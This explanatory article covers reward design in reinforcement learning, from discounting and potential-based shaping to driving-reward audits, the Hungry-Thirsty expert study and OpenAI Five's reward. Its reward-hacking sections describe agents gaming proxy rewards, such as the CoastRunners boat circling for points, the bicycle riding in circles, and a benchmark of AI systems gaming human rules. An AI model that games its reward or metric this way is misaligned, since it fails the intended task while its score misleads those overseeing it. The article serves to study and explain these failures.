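# Reward design in reinforcement learning, and methods that learn without hand-written rewards

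## What a reward function is and why writing one is hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Researchers have used it to play board games and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to refine large language models after their initial training on text. A rule called the reward function gives the program a number at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to make the total as large as possible, so nobody has to show the program the correct move. Somebody does have to decide what to reward. This is easy in a board game, where the rules define who wins, but harder in a long video game, driving or conversation, and many researchers have looked for ways to get the reward from something other than a formula written by the designer.

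*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) argues that rewards are useful because the designer only has to know how to rate a solution, not how to find one, so the program can outperform the designer. A Go program surpassed the best human player this way in 2016. The drawback is that the designer controls behaviour only indirectly, because the algorithm optimises the reward as written, which may differ from what the designer intended.

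### Agents, policies and returns

The learner in this setting is the agent. At each step it observes the state of its environment (the position on a board, the speed and lean of a bicycle) and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training means changing the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Designers usually discount it: a reward that arrives t steps into the episode counts for γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Written out, the return is

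r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and G, an agent starts on A and can step left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for entering G, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to G takes three steps, with rewards 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. One that steps to B, goes back to A and then walks to G takes five steps, for a return of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. One that paces between A and B forever gets 0. Discounting alone makes the direct route the best, because the reward function doesn't penalize extra steps.

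### The reward and the task metric

In the corridor the reward and the designer's purpose coincide. In general they are separate things. The task metric is the measure by which the designer judges the trained policy, for instance how often a robot puts the part in the right place; the reward is what the algorithm trains on. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew the line by analogy with evolution, which gave animals hunger and pleasure as immediate signals while selecting them for reproductive success. They then posed the choice of a reward as an optimisation problem of its own. In the notation of Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, the problem is to find

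R* = argmax over R of E[M(τ)], where τ is a run of the policy π_R.

Here M is the task metric, π_R is the policy that a given learning algorithm produces when it trains on R, and E is the average over runs. The best reward function is the one whose trained policy does best on the metric. Singh and colleagues scored the agent's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes, rather than only the finished policy. R enters the formula only through the policy it leads to, so it doesn't have to resemble M.

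The experiments in the 2009 paper show how much the best reward function can differ from the task metric. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The task metric is its fitness, which goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each a different set of four numbers for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Giving the agent a reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly. The best function gave 1.0 for fed and thirsty, 0.5 for fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for hungry and not thirsty, and −0.05 for hungry and thirsty.

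A hungry agent received an extra penalty of 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty, although thirst itself does not reduce fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best function that ignored thirst included a penalty of this kind. Performance depended heavily on the penalty's size. It peaked at 0.04, and functions that made quenched thirst too attractive produced agents that kept drinking and ate too rarely.

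These experiments used Q-learning, which would eventually converge on the optimal policy even with the plain fitness reward. The hint about water helped because the agent had a limited lifetime in which to learn. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, which makes it hard to work out on paper. Testing all 3,240 candidates is feasible on a grid, but for larger tasks experts mostly search by hand, through trial and error.

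### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward comes rarely, typically only for final success or failure. It tends to be faithful to the task, since it is often just the task metric, but it is slow to learn from. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a corridor of 60 squares as an example. An agent that moves at random needs roughly 3,500 steps to reach the far end for the first time. Until then every reward is 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over the other. When the reward does come, the algorithm still has to work out which earlier steps led to it.

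A dense reward comes on most steps, for partial progress or approved behaviour. On the 60-square corridor, Q-learning learned faster with a penalty of 1 for each step and a reward of 1 at the goal than with the goal reward alone, because an agent penalised at every step steers away from what it has already tried. Sowerby and colleagues then added 19 evenly spaced subgoals, each with a slightly milder penalty of 0.7. This made learning slower than with no subgoals, though most designers would expect it to help. An optimisation program chose subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal, and the agent learned much faster with these than with the equal ones.

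Writing a reward function that specifies the right task is a separate difficulty. Sowerby and colleagues drew about ten million reward functions at random for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. About 5,000 of them, or 0.05 per cent, made the intended policy optimal. The figure gives some idea of how few reward functions work even in a toy world, although designers don't write them at random.

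According to Roy, a reward function must let the agent learn efficiently and must also produce the behaviour the designer intended. These demands often conflict, usually when the function rewards a useful intermediate step.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which such a reward does as much damage as possible. The environment has three states. The agent gets no reward in the common state, and each attempt to leave it has only a small chance of success. A successful attempt takes the agent to a stepping stone, where each step gives a reward of −1. The stepping stone leads to a goal with a large reward, and the agent then returns to the common state. If the goal's reward is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, a full round takes an average of 102 steps and earns a total reward of 99, a little under 1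 per step.

A designer trying to help might give the stepping stone a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's. An agent that stays on the stepping stone then collects 5 per step, while one that makes the full round collects 105 in 102 steps. Training on the new reward therefore produces an agent that never leaves the stepping stone. Under the original reward, that agent loses 1 per step, the worst any policy can do. The result requires a goal that the agent cannot revisit often and a stepping stone where it can stay. Marklund and colleagues proved it only for this environment, but they expect the same problem wherever those two conditions hold.

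### Shaping that leaves the task alone

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task's own reward to speed up learning. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's reward and F is the extra reward, but the designer still judges the agent by R alone. The designer therefore needs to know which extra rewards are safe to add.

In the four-square corridor, a designer might add a progress bonus of 0.5 for each step that brings the agent nearer to G, and nothing for steps away from it. The direct walk then has a return of 2.17. Pacing between A and B forever collects the bonus on every second step, for a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 = 2.63, so the agent gets a higher return by never reaching G. A bonus below about 0.27 would be harmless here, but with a discount factor of 0.99 that threshold drops to about 0.02.

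Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. In the corridor it could be minus the number of steps left to the goal: −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at G. For a step from s to s′, pay

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Leave discounting aside for a moment by setting γ to 1. The step from A to B pays +1 and the step back pays −1, so the round trip pays nothing. The same holds for any loop, however long, because each visit to a state adds its potential on the way in and subtracts it on the way out. With discounting, the terms still cancel in pairs. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the extra rewards add up to

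[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and each later pair of adjacent brackets cancels in the same way, leaving two terms. One is γⁿΦ(sₙ), which is 0 if the run ends at G and shrinks to 0 if the run never ends. The other is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy that starts from A therefore gains exactly 3, so their ranking cannot change.

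| Behaviour from A | Task reward only | Plus 0.5 per step nearer | Plus potential-based extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.81 | 2.17 | 3.81 |
| Back to A once, then to G | 0.66 | 2.25 | 3.66 |
| Between A and B for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 3.00 |

With the plain bonus, the ranking is reversed, and even the agent that doubles back once earns more reward than the one that walks straight to the goal.

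Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, any change that does not have this form may make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The theorem does not provide a useful potential. A potential that is the same everywhere is safe but gives the agent no guidance, so the designer still needs a decent guess about which states are promising. The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current methods revise their extra rewards while the agent learns, and that the classical result does not automatically cover them.

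### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. Because the goal was too far away to find by chance, they rewarded progress towards it. Like the pacing agent in the corridor, theirs learned to collect the reward repeatedly, in this case by riding in circles. It earned the reward while heading towards the goal and was not penalised for heading away. According to Bahrpeyma, this failure prompted Ng and colleagues to look for their theorem a year later. About twenty years on, single agents with newer algorithms learned to balance and steer without shaping.

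The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players see the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle widely and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

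DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later described the reward for the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not based on a potential. That description fits Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle better than the CoastRunners boat. Randløv and Alstrøm had a sound task reward, for reaching the goal, and added a second reward that undermined it. CoastRunners gave no direct reward for getting round the course, so it had no sound task reward for shaping to preserve. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer starts from, and in this game that policy may well have been to circle in the lagoon. OpenAI instead suggested using human demonstrations and human feedback on the agent's behaviour.

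### Reward hacking

Both cases are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines this formally by comparing the true reward function with the proxy on which the agent trains. For a given set of policies, the proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. The 0.5 bonus in the corridor makes the proxy hackable, since switching from walking to pacing raises the proxy return from 2.17 to 2.63 and cuts the true return from 0.81 to 0. The potential-based extra does not make it hackable, because it leaves the order of all policies unchanged.

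Very few proxy rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions rates all policies equally. A proxy that agrees with the true reward about nearly everything is still hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. This doesn't imply that a particular training run will find such a change, and a weak algorithm may never do so. Roy notes that specifying rewards appears to get harder as algorithms become more capable, as one would expect if better search finds more of these changes.

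These gaps can also occur outside video games. Ten years after he co-wrote the account of the boat, Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026) on SocioHack, a benchmark from King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute. It measures how well AI systems learn to game rules made for people, such as those for credit-card points and school grades.

### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

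A careful designer may also find that no correct reward function exists. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants the two presses to match but does not mind which colour they are. If the reward depends only on the room and the button, red earns a and blue earns b in the first room, and red earns c and blue earns d in the second, after discounting. The two matching policies earn a + c and b + d, and the two mismatched ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of numbers can make both matching policies beat both mismatched ones.

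Abel and colleagues studied this limit in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole runs, and proved that each kind includes some tasks that no reward on single steps can express. They also gave an efficient procedure that, for a small environment with known rules, either constructs a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. In the two-room example, the designer can get round the problem by recording the first press in the state, so that the reward in the second room can depend on whether the colours match.

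## How experts write rewards: driving research and a gridworld test

Two studies examined how often specialists get a reward function wrong, which single cases like the circling bicycle and the circling boat can't show. One reviewed published research on self-driving cars, and the other observed 30 people working on a small task. Most of the reward functions they examined had serious faults.

### Why driving is hard to score

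In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward function for ten of these, usually by writing to its designers.

To write a reward function for driving, a designer has to measure progress, time, collisions, compliance with the law, fuel use, wear on the car, passenger comfort and the effects on everybody outside the car, then combine them into one number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and local residents would weigh these differently, and the right weights may vary by region. Much of the value of a drive comes at its end, when the car arrives or fails to, so designers are tempted to add rewards along the way. There is no accepted method for telling whether one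 reward function is better than another, so in practice designers train an agent and look at what it does.

Even progress towards the destination is awkward to score. The obvious reward is the fraction of the route completed, so that a full trip scores 1. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway then averages 0.5 per trip, as does one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

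Combining the parts of a reward is no easier, because they come in different units. For example, breaking the law can lead to a fine, lost time or a prison sentence. A designer could convert everything into money, as the US Department of Transportation already does for small reductions in the risk of death, which it valued in 2020 at the equivalent of $11.6 million per life saved. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving research that had trained an agent on a reward measured in money.

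### Checking a reward on paper

They proposed eight sanity checks, most of which need no training run. The first checks for unsafe shaping. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A reward for anything other than outcomes counts as shaping, which needs a guarantee like the one potential-based shaping provides. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used shaping. Their reward functions penalised changing lanes, straying from the centre of the lane, steering anything but straight, or having the turn signal on, and one rewarded overtaking.

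These are reasonable habits for a driver, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the 13 publications were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task's own reward or discussed whether it was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two, on a racing game, reported that the reward favoured the middle of the track, so the cars stayed there instead of taking the fastest line.

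The second check compares the returns of two runs that everybody would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a car that stays parked and a clearly worse one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

The reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h increase in speed, and subtracts up to 2 for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane as it crashes and 0.00002 for the collision damage. Its total is about 501, while the parked car gets 0.

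Other checks cover outcomes that the reward omits, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills penalises the same damage twice. Another check is whether the publication describes the whole problem: the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten publications described all four.

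### How much crashing a reward allows

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues tested these two more finely by finding the crash rate, which they call an indifference point, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying put 0 and a crash −100. A car that arrives with probability p, and otherwise crashes, has an expected return of

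10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

This equals 0, the return for staying parked, when p = 10/11. Even with a crash penalty ten times the size of the reward, a car that crashes on fewer than one drive in eleven scores better by driving than by staying parked.

To turn this into a distance, Knox and colleagues counted the completed drives per collision and added half a drive for the unfinished one. With 10 km drives, the example gives 10.5 drives, or 105 km, per collision.

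One of the two reward functions came from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. A crossing of about 20 metres that takes four seconds has a return of 0.8. A crash halfway has −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit has −1. The indifference point is

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835,

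which is about five crossings per crash, or one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward function, from a project called LeTS-Drive, penalised collisions more heavily the faster the car was going. Its indifference point was 1.02 km per collision.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per police-reported crash, then divided by 37 to estimate the distance for drunk drivers of that age. The LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, would still favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. This implies that the teenager travels roughly 2,000 km per collision. To require that distance per collision in the example with 10 km drives, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 100 to about 2,000.

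The comparison is rough, but its problems don't account for a factor of 2,000. Both tasks cover only a few difficult metres, while the human figures average over every kind of road and leave out unreported crashes. One of the seven functions that failed the earlier check was for a racing video game, where road safety is the wrong standard.

A designer might defend a mild collision penalty by arguing that an untrained agent crashes constantly. Under a realistic penalty, the agent would correctly conclude that it should not drive, and so would never learn how. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives tolerably or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. Both approaches require the designer to specify the true value, which a reward function with only a mild penalty omits.

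### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the agent drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues later surveyed 24 practitioners from various fields, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

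Trial and error has some merit. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular reward loopholes in the driving literature, and they think this may be because designers fix the reward when they see an agent driving in circles. They also consider trial and error legitimate when the designer is tuning a shaping reward that is kept separate from the task's reward, or when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

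They worry that the designer tests each version of the reward with one algorithm, one group of settings and usually a short training run. The final version may work only under those conditions. Researchers who then use it to compare algorithms will give an advantage to the one they tuned it on. In 2021 Knox and colleagues knew of no research on how much this mattered.

### The same rewards under different algorithms

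Booth and colleagues measured it two years later. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, now known as Hungry-Thirsty, in which thirst prevents eating and returns with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal relieves hunger for one step. The task metric is still the number of steps without hunger, but an episode lasts only 200 steps.

A reward function here is a list of four numbers, one each for the states hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty, in that order. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 such lists and ranked the lists by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the lists again.

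The rankings were almost unrelated. Booth and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and was 0.11 between the rankings at two learning rates (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.12 means that two rankings put 56 per cent of pairs in the same order. Knowing which of two reward functions worked better at one discount factor therefore predicts which works better at another only slightly better than chance.

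The list [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme example. In 1,000 further training runs at each discount factor, agents trained with this list were fed for an average of 43 to 51 of the 200 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, and 2 to 10 steps when it was 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network methods, DDQN, PPO and A2C. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms. PPO and A2C agreed somewhat more, with a tau of 0.25, and were the only pair with the same best reward function, the plain task metric.

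Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each ranking rests on ten runs per reward function. In the first ten runs, one function averaged about 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 new runs, DDQN's average was between 19 and 37, and A2C's was below 12. The gap remained but was smaller, as one would expect for a case picked because it was extreme.

Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A reward function is overfitted if it beats some alternative under the conditions in which the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative over a wider range. They recommend that researchers write two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it, and compare algorithms only on the first.

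### Thirty experts on a small grid

They then asked 30 people to solve Hungry-Thirsty in an hour-long session. Some were experts only in a loose sense, since passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Eighteen were doctoral students or above, and seven were undergraduates. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. The ten best would win a $10 bonus.

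Shaping the reward was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, but 97 per cent of the experts did it anyway. They tried about four reward functions each on average.

Booth and colleagues ran two checks on the submissions, one of them for overfitting. They retrained agents on the reward functions each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a rejected function clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants the test could apply to, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept it fed for less than one step.

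The 68 per cent figure depends on a low threshold. "Clearly" meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of 4 per 200-step episode, and a rejected function had several chances to reach that threshold. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share was 11 of 24, or 46 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether each submitted reward function encoded the task. Without using a learning algorithm, they computed the best policy under the participant's reward and compared it with the best policy under the task metric. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submissions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of the participants had written a reward function that failed to encode the task. The program chose new positions for the food and water for each new agent, so a participant who trained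 only a few agents could easily have missed the difficult layouts.

This result is more worrying than the overfitting, which a better algorithm may overcome. When a reward function describes the wrong task, a better algorithm finds the wrong behaviour more reliably.

### Judging states one at a time

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and the transcripts suggest why so many failed. Most (83 per cent) went through the four states and judged how good each one was. For example, fed and not thirsty is the best state, so it gets 1; hungry and thirsty is the worst, so it gets −1; and the other two get values in between. When choosing a value for the last state, one participant said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time, so that the result depends on how long it can stay in each state.

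The reward function [0, 0.95, 0, 1] gives 0 whenever the agent is thirsty, 0.95 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 1 when it is neither. This ranking of states seems defensible, but an agent that stands at the water and drinks on every step is never thirsty, so it collects 0.95 per step indefinitely.

Compare an agent that leaves to eat, with food three steps away, the shortest distance on the four-by-four grid. Suppose it is lucky and gets there before thirst strikes:

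- three steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 3 × 0.95 = 2.85
- ten steps of eating on average, the last of which brings on thirst: 9 × 1 + 0 = 9
- three steps back to the water, thirsty: 0
- one drink: 0.95

The trip takes 17 steps and earns 12.8. In the same 17 steps the agent at the water earns 16.15.

Shorter visits to the food don't help. Each step of eating earns 0.05 more than a step of drinking, but it has a one-in-ten chance of making the agent thirsty, and the agent then spends at least three steps walking back to the water, earning no reward. The expected loss is at least 0.1 × 3 × 0.95 = 0.285, nearly six times the gain. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat, which scores zero on the task metric.

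The table gives the average reward per step for the two behaviours. The agent that fetches food heads for it whenever it isn't thirsty and turns back towards water as soon as it becomes thirsty, so the average includes trips cut short by thirst. The figures ignore discounting and assume that the agent can become thirsty on any step when it doesn't drink. Three and nine steps are the shortest and longest distances between food and water on the small grid.

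| Reward function | Stay at the water | Fetch food 3 steps away | Fetch food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| [0, 0.95, 0, 1] | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The last row is a reward function that a participant submitted. It works when the food is close, because the reward for eating makes up for the walk. When the food is nine steps away, staying at the water yields more reward. Booth and colleagues computed the best policies and likewise found that this function passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. Whether it works depends on the distance and on how often thirst returns, so a designer can't tell from the four numbers alone where it starts to fail and has to work out whole runs.

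Hungry-Thirsty is one small task, and its reward may be unusually easy to get wrong, but the driving rewards failed in a similar way. CARLA's reward for progress and its penalty for a collision each have a sensible sign, and the problem appears only when you add them up over a whole drive.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking of runs

If people are poor at judging what a reward function will add up to, a tool could do the adding for them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed one, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Somebody who knows the task ranks a few runs from best to worst. The program ranks the same runs by their return under the proposed reward function, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

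(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y counts those tied only in the person's ranking. Computing the measure doesn't require knowing the correct reward function. Potential-based shaping doesn't change its value if the runs being compared start in the same way.

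The paper's own example is another driving reward, with returns of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a car that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes, for an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the risky car above the parked one, but most people would rank them the other way around. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. It counts all disagreements equally, but this one determines whether an unsafe car goes on the road, so a designer would also need to look at which pairs disagree.

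To test the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and asked which would train the better agent. Participants who saw only the numbers chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the coefficient they were right 93 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also found the work less taxing.

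In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse option gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and agents trained on it ended up fed for only one or two steps in 200. So the study mostly tested whether practitioners could spot this flaw, and without help they often couldn't. It is weaker evidence that the coefficient would help on a real task, because only eleven people took part and they chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own. The "expert" ranking of 12 runs also came from the task metric itself, so the coefficient already incorporated the right answer. For driving, someone would have to rank the runs by hand.

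A follow-up addressed two of these points. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. This time a person had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All the participants could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

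Agents trained on the rewards of those six participants landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, against 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was barely statistically significant. Muslimani and colleagues report a standard error of 20 points for the group of five, and one complete success and four complete failures would produce exactly that average and standard error.

Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. With the environment's standard reward function, the craft landed on the pad every time, so good weights existed. A program that fitted the eight weights directly to the 148 judgements reached 70 per cent, about the same as the six people who had the coefficient.

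## Dota 2 and Generals.io: a detailed reward against winning alone

Lunar Lander had eight reward weights. The agents that OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019 to play Dota 2, a commercial video game, had 21 and beat the world champions. A game with a winner also allows a much shorter, sparse reward function of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing else. In 2026 an agent trained on this reward alone reached the top of the public rankings in Generals.io, a smaller strategy game.

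### Why a win is hard to learn from

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map, and each player controls one character, or hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Heroes gain gold and experience, which make them stronger, largely by killing enemy heroes and creeps, which are small computer-controlled soldiers. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a system built by OpenAI that chose an action for each hero on every fourth frame. It made about 20,000 decisions per hero in a game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go.

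If the only reward comes at the end of the game, all these decisions share that one reward. A winning team will have made many bad moves and a losing team many good ones, so the algorithm needs very many games to tell good moves from bad.

Discounting adds to the difficulty. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor γ by its horizon, the game time per step divided by 1 − γ. Each step takes 0.133 seconds, so a horizon of 180 seconds, the usual setting in their smaller experiments, means a γ of about 0.9993. A win 45 minutes away is 15 horizons away, so it counts for about e⁻¹⁵, or three ten-millionths, of its undiscounted value. A longer horizon discounts the win less, but each estimate of the return then includes luck and mistakes from many more steps.

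### OpenAI Five's reward

Members of the team wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, from their knowledge of the game. They made only minor changes later, unlike the designers of the driving rewards, who had tuned theirs by trial and error. These are some of the weights:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
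| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Striking the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | The hero |

Berner and colleagues gave killing an enemy hero a negative weight because a kill also brings gold and experience, and they thought the rewards for those alone made kills too valuable. If a kill brings 300 of each, the gold is worth 1.8 and the experience 0.6, and the deduction lowers the total from 2.4 to 1.8. The −0.16 weight for finishing off a creep has the same purpose and leaves a total reward of about 0.4.

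The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. When an enemy hero dies and loses 1, the enemy average falls by 0.2, so every hero on the other side gains 0.2. The rewards of all ten heroes always add up to zero. Without the subtraction, both teams could raise their returns in self-play, where OpenAI Five controls both, by gathering gold without fighting, much as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling in its lagoon.

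Heroes grow so strong during a game that the late stages produce far more reward than the early ones, and the learner would concentrate on them. To compensate, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10 min),

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes and 0.216 after thirty. A barracks that falls after thirty minutes therefore earns about 1.3, while winning still earns 5.

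The last adjustment, which Berner and colleagues call team spirit, shares rewards among teammates. If ρ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ the average over its team, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ is between 0 and 1. Suppose τ is 0.3 and one hero earns 1 while its four teammates earn nothing. The team average is 0.2, so that hero keeps 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total is still 1.

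The team wins or loses together, so the designers ultimately wanted τ to be 1. But with full sharing, a hero's reward depends mostly on what the other four do, which makes it hard to learn basic fighting skills. Training began with τ at 0.3 and ended with it at 1. In smaller experiments, agents with no sharing improved fastest at first, and a τ of 0.5 worked best somewhat later.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward function loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the guarantee does not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, so gains and losses don't cancel as they would with a potential.

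### Beating the champions, and a run without the detail

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 per cent of them, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. All these matches used 17 of the game's 117 heroes. People wrote the reward function and also the scripts that bought items and chose which abilities to improve.

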